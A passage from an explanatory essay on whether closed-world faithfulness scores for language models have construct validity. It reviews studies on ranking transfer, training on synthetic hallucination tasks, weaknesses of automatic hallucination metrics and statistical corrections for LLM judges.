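Psychologists can't observe depression directly, so they infer it from questionnaire answers and then have to show that the questionnaire measures depression. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies psychologists' methods to tests of language models. The table extends the idea to faithfulness.

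| Kind of validity | Depression questionnaire | Closed faithfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | The questions cover all the main symptoms | The schema covers the kinds of claim that the texts make |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of depression | Models rank in a similar order when people check every claim |
| Discriminant | Scores don't track unrelated traits | The score doesn't mainly track length, refusals or model size |
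| Predictive | Scores forecast later episodes | Models with better scores make fewer unsupported claims in later use |

A score's validity also depends on what someone concludes from it. Checking text against The Eagle's record gives good evidence of how often a system gets the price wrong, but weak evidence of how often it invents things.

A test can look sound and still fail on discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined a test of social bias in which a model reads about Maria and John going to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The test's ranking of models agreed better with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks.

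Alaa and colleagues tested whether scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, predict performance on real hospital cases. They matched each question to ten cases that involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the cases, while Llama 3 got 54% of the questions and 48% of the cases. Across the seven models in their results, the rank correlation between the two scores is about zero. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, it got 29% of the matching cases right, compared with 28% overall. The matching was rough, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, so the study may understate the link between the two scores.

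They also used a medical ontology to compare the exam's content with that of the hospital notes. The notes contained far more medical concepts per case, and the exam questions focused more on diagnosis than on treatment. An evaluator could use the same approach to find which kinds of claim a faithfulness schema leaves out.

Such checks are uncommon. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors acknowledge what their definition of an ability excludes and measure the ability's components separately.

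### What a closed score implies for the whole text

Suppose a text makes N claims. The schema can express a share s of them, and a share e_in of those are errors. Let e_out be the error rate among the claims that the schema can't express. The text then has s·e_in·N errors inside the schema and (1 − s)·e_out·N outside it, so the total error rate is

e = s·e_in + (1 − s)·e_out.

A closed check measures e_in but not e_out, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The total error rate therefore lies between s·e_in and s·e_in + (1 − s). The table shows this range when e_in is 5%.

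| Expressible share (s) | Lowest total error rate | Highest total error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 2% | 62% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | 9.8% |

The width of the range is always 1 − s. If the developer removed every error inside the schema, the range in the first row would only fall to between 0% and 60%.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose s is 0.4 for two models, and model A's error rate inside the schema is 5 points lower than model B's. That lowers A's total error rate by 2 points relative to B's. If A's error rate outside the schema is more than 3.3 points higher than B's, A is less faithful overall.

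The expressible share, s, can also change. If e_in is 5%, e_out is 20% and s is 0.4, the total is 14%. If a model starts writing more about atmosphere and clientele, s might fall to 0.2, which would raise the total to 17% while the closed score stays the same.

Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range:

- **A sample of the other claims.** If people check 100 random claims from outside the schema and find 20 unsupported, e_out is probably between 12% and 28%. In the first row of the table, the total is then between about 9% and 19%.
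- **A limit on how much the two rates differ.** If earlier studies of similar texts showed that e_out was between one and three times e_in, the total would be between 5% and 11%.
- **The metric's recall.** The extraction metric for basketball reports found about a quarter of all errors. If a metric with that recall correctly found 2 errors per 100 claims, there would be about 8 in total. But recall can fall as systems learn to avoid simple errors.
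- **A larger schema.** This raises s directly, although mapping errors may increase too.

All of these calculations need a count of claims, which depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text.

### The argument for transfer

The bounds treat e_out as completely unknown. A defender of closed scores could reply that it is related to e_in:

1. The same weaknesses in a model cause errors inside and outside the schema.
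2. Models with fewer errors inside it therefore tend to have fewer outside it, so the ranking carries over even if the error rates don't.
3. This remains true when developers train their models to do well on the closed task.

If all of this is right, a closed-world score can help developers choose and train models for open-ended writing, even though it can't give the models' overall error rates.

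### Do the errors share causes?

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) provides some evidence. In it, 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered 3,000 factual questions, each asked both alone and as one of five in a longer request.

For nearly every model, the answers in the two formats were both right or both wrong in 73% to 78% of cases. If a model got 40% right in each format and the results were independent, they would match in 52% of cases, so success in one format helps predict success in the other. Models also relied on more similar internal components for the two answers when the results matched than when they didn't.

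The error rates carried over less well. Almost all the models were less accurate in the longer answers, where accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. After four correct answers in a row, the next one was right 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three wrong ones. Ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum within an answer, but the pattern may partly reflect the choice of topics. Half came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, and a run of correct answers is more likely on a familiar topic.

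*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also reports that, across 14 models, those that wrote more accurate open-ended descriptions tended to be better at finding the errors in fixed, labelled texts. The paper suggests that both tasks depend on the model's memory for facts.

Neither study tested claims that a schema can't express. Every question in ul Islam and colleagues' test had a definite answer, so the study shows that a model can still get a fact right when the format changes. It doesn't show that a model that recalls dates correctly will also avoid inventing a restaurant's clientele. Recall also matters less when the model is given the source. Nemotron's errors on WebNLG were plausible elaborations rather than garbled names, which suggests that a model can largely stop garbling names and still add unsupported details.

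### Do the rankings carry over?

Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, tested whether closed-world scores carry over to open-ended text, using 11 models that describe images. Each model wrote a detailed description of every image. Three small language models then read the description, and each answered three versions of a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" An answer counted only if all nine replies agreed. The researchers repeated this for the 80 object types in MSCOCO and compared the answers with the image labels.

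The models' ranking on free descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.2 with their ranking on POPE, a benchmark that asks a model directly whether an image contains certain objects. The correlation rose to 0.4 when the models were asked about all 80 objects for every image. One model, LLaVA-v1.3, said "yes" so readily that only 58% of the objects it confirmed on POPE were present, yet it came second on free descriptions.

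The ranking held up better when the models still wrote free descriptions but were scored against a different list of objects. With the longer Objects365 list, all the scores fell, but their rank correlation with the MSCOCO results was 0.90 after one model was excluded as an outlier. For all 11 models, the correlation calculated from the published main scores is about 0.7, largely because LLaVA-v1.5 moved from ninth place to second. Scores from a closed list applied to open-ended text therefore seem to carry over better than scores from closed questions, at least from one list of objects to another. Neither list covers actions, relations or moods.

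Desai and colleagues found more generally that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks' model rankings better than a shared subject did. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks with uninformative or unreliable rankings. The regression coefficients were 0.28 for format and 0.14 for subject. When they compared benchmarks that use an LLM judge with all the others, the coefficient for format was 0.53 and a shared subject no longer had a positive effect. A schema lookup and an LLM judge might therefore rank models differently even if both were meant to measure faithfulness. Most of the benchmarks covered other subjects, such as reasoning, bias and refusal, so the effect could be smaller for faithfulness.

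Agreement between rankings can also be misleading, because larger models tend to do better on many tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 tasks, most of them reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score predictable from model size.

He then looked for the abilities behind the scores with a *latent factor model*,

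x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of test scores, f is its list of underlying abilities, L contains the strength of each ability's effect on each score, and e is measurement error. Two tests with convergent validity should depend strongly on the same ability, and a test of something else should depend on it less. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. It was moderately related to model size, so it may partly stand for size and not for any particular skill.

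In Kearns's own version, abilities depend on size, and a curve relates them to scores. The two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Most of this change seems to come from the curve, because a version with the curve but no size term gave nearly the same split. His version also predicted performance on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

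A high correlation between closed-world and open-ended faithfulness scores would mean little if the models tested ranged from 1 billion to 500 billion parameters. Developers usually choose between models of similar size, and the correlation among those may be much weaker.

### Does training on a closed task break the link?

In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) trained two 13-billion-parameter models on a simple closed task. Each prompt contained a list of names and asked for the first few that began with a certain letter. Any name not on the list was a hallucination, which a program could detect at once.

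They trained the model in two ways. One changed all its weights, and the other kept them fixed and learned a string of numbers that is fed to the model after its *system message*, the general instructions that come before a user's request. They also tried adding *reference data*, ordinary prompts on which the model was trained to keep giving its usual answers. GPT-4 then checked the model's meeting summaries, clinical reports and answers to search queries for unsupported claims. The table shows the average share of outputs that contained one.

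| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| All weights, names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| All weights, names and reference data | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message, names only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, names and reference data | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Training on a closed task can therefore make open-ended text more faithful or much less faithful. Even the best method gave uneven results. Most of Orca's improvement came from clinical reports, where the rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%, while the other two tasks improved by about two points each. Vicuna got slightly worse at meeting summaries. A developer can't tell from the names task score which of these outcomes occurred, and so has to check the open-ended text as well.

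Kaul and colleagues also trained models on the closed task of listing which objects were present in or absent from an image. LLaVA-v1.5's precision on free descriptions rose from 69.9% to 87.2%. But they measured precision on the same 80 object types used in training, so the result doesn't show whether the model also invented fewer things outside the list. TLC-A, the captioning method aimed at those 80 object types, improved only the closed score.

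### Open metrics have validity problems too

An evaluator who rejects closed-world scores needs another measure. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six sets of automatic metrics on four datasets of dialogue and question answering, using 37 language models with up to 70 billion parameters, in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics – The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*. The table shows how well some of the metrics matched human labels on five subsets of the data. Guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

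| Metric | Worst subset | Best subset | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble of five metrics | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Q² (compares answers to questions about the text) | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic (entailment model trained on dialogue) | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Similarity in meaning to the source | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| UniEval (trained consistency checker) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

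The comparison is approximate because the researchers measured agreement differently for metrics that give a yes or no and metrics that give a continuous score. Still, every metric except GPT-4 performed at or near chance on at least one subset. The metrics also correlated weakly with each other, which indicates poor convergent validity. Some looked accurate only because they labelled every text a hallucination in datasets where most texts were hallucinations.

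Refusals caused further disagreement between the metrics. The Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores for similarity to the source but high scores from Critic and GPT-4. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about Gemma depending on the metric.

Some of these metrics also respond to words that have nothing to do with faithfulness. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were common in highly rated summaries and built stock phrases from them, such as "the document discusses". For four of the six metrics they tested, adding such a phrase to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's real errors did. A phrase on its own scored more than 0.2 higher than the original summary. In one hand-picked example, the phrase raised the score of a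 claim about water having a "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

These phrases barely changed the scores from the sixth metric, which uses a prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade the summary. But its scores sometimes reflected facts from the model's training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements. In 3.1% of cases, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a false one that the article supported. With unaltered articles, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. It is therefore less reliable for measuring faithfulness when a source is wrong, fictional or newer than the model.

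A slot aligner would ignore the phrase "the document discusses", but it also ignores an invented claim that the chef won a prize. Evaluators must therefore choose between a score that misses whole kinds of error and one that irrelevant wording can change.

A fixed answer list makes scoring repeatable but doesn't guarantee reliable results, because the model's answers can still change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that results on closed tests such as TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a medical test, vary considerably with the wording of the prompt.

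### Combining closed and open checks

An evaluator can use a schema for the facts that matter most and an open method for everything else. For a hospital discharge note, a program could compare every drug, dose and allergy with the patient's record, and an LLM judge could check the remaining claims. The evaluator should report the two error rates separately. If a note contains five drug facts and 95 other claims, and the only error is a wrong dose, the overall error rate is 1%, but 20% of the drug facts are wrong.

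The closest tests of a separate check for high-stakes facts merged several metrics into one number, so they don't show how well a separate check would work. Kulkarni and colleagues' ensemble did slightly worse on average than GPT-4 alone. RadCliQ, the combined metric for X-ray reports, did only slightly better than RadGraph, one of its parts.

*RefChecker* (2024) sorts claims into those the reference supports, those it contradicts, and those it neither supports nor contradicts, and reports each group as a share of all claims. It also reports how often a model abstains. In the sentence about The Eagle, "popular with students" would fall into the third group, so it would be reported without being called false.

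The evaluator still has to choose which share of claims to rank models by. RefChecker's human evaluation ranks them by contradictions, so a model could move up by replacing contradictions with invented claims that the reference doesn't mention. In the same evaluation, answers that copied more from the source had more supported claims, so a high share of supported claims may partly reflect copying.

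**Correcting a judge's known errors.** People can label a sample of claims to find out how often an LLM judge is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two rates, the share of supported claims that the judge accepts (q₁) and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects (q₀). If θ is the true share of supported claims, the share that the judge accepts is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

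Suppose a judge accepts 85% of a model's claims, and in the labelled sample it accepts 95% of supported claims but rejects only 40% of unsupported ones. The true supported share is then 0.25/0.35, or about 71%. If the judge actually rejects only 30% of unsupported claims, the share is 60%. A small error in q₀, the rejection rate for unsupported claims, can therefore change the result a lot, and the paper recommends confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the labelled sample as well.

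**Correcting the average directly.** *Prediction-powered inference*, which *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes, adds the average difference between human and automatic scores to the automatic average:

estimate = automatic average for all texts + average of (human score − automatic score) in the sample.

A schema can supply the automatic score, which human checks then correct. Suppose a closed check of 10,000 texts finds errors in 2% of the claims it covers. People then check every claim in 200 of these texts, chosen at random, and find an error rate of 14%, while the closed check found 3% in the same 200. Adding the 11-point difference to the original 2% gives an estimate of 13% for all the texts. Because people also checked claims outside the schema, this estimate has an ordinary margin of error in place of the wide bounds.

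The closed score saves more human work when it has higher convergent validity, measured here by ρ, its correlation with human scores across texts. A later version of the method gives the automatic scores an adjustable weight, which can be zero if they are useless. With the best weight and a very large number of unchecked texts, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the human sample alone. Checking 200 texts is then as informative as checking about 267 without the closed score if ρ is 0.5, and about 1,050 if ρ is 0.9.

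Using a language-model judge's probabilities for each label, instead of only its most likely label, may also help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this choice can affect how precise the corrected estimates are. The paper also notes that treating automatic labels as human labels can bias later statistical analysis.

A correction for one model may be wrong for another. Priyanka and colleagues' judges mostly missed the kind of error that Nemotron made, so they would seem much more accurate on a sample of T5-large's texts than on a sample of Nemotron's. An evaluator therefore needs a new sample for each model. At the roughly $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking 200 texts would cost about $800 per model. At Thomson and Reiter's $30 per basketball report, it would cost $6,000.
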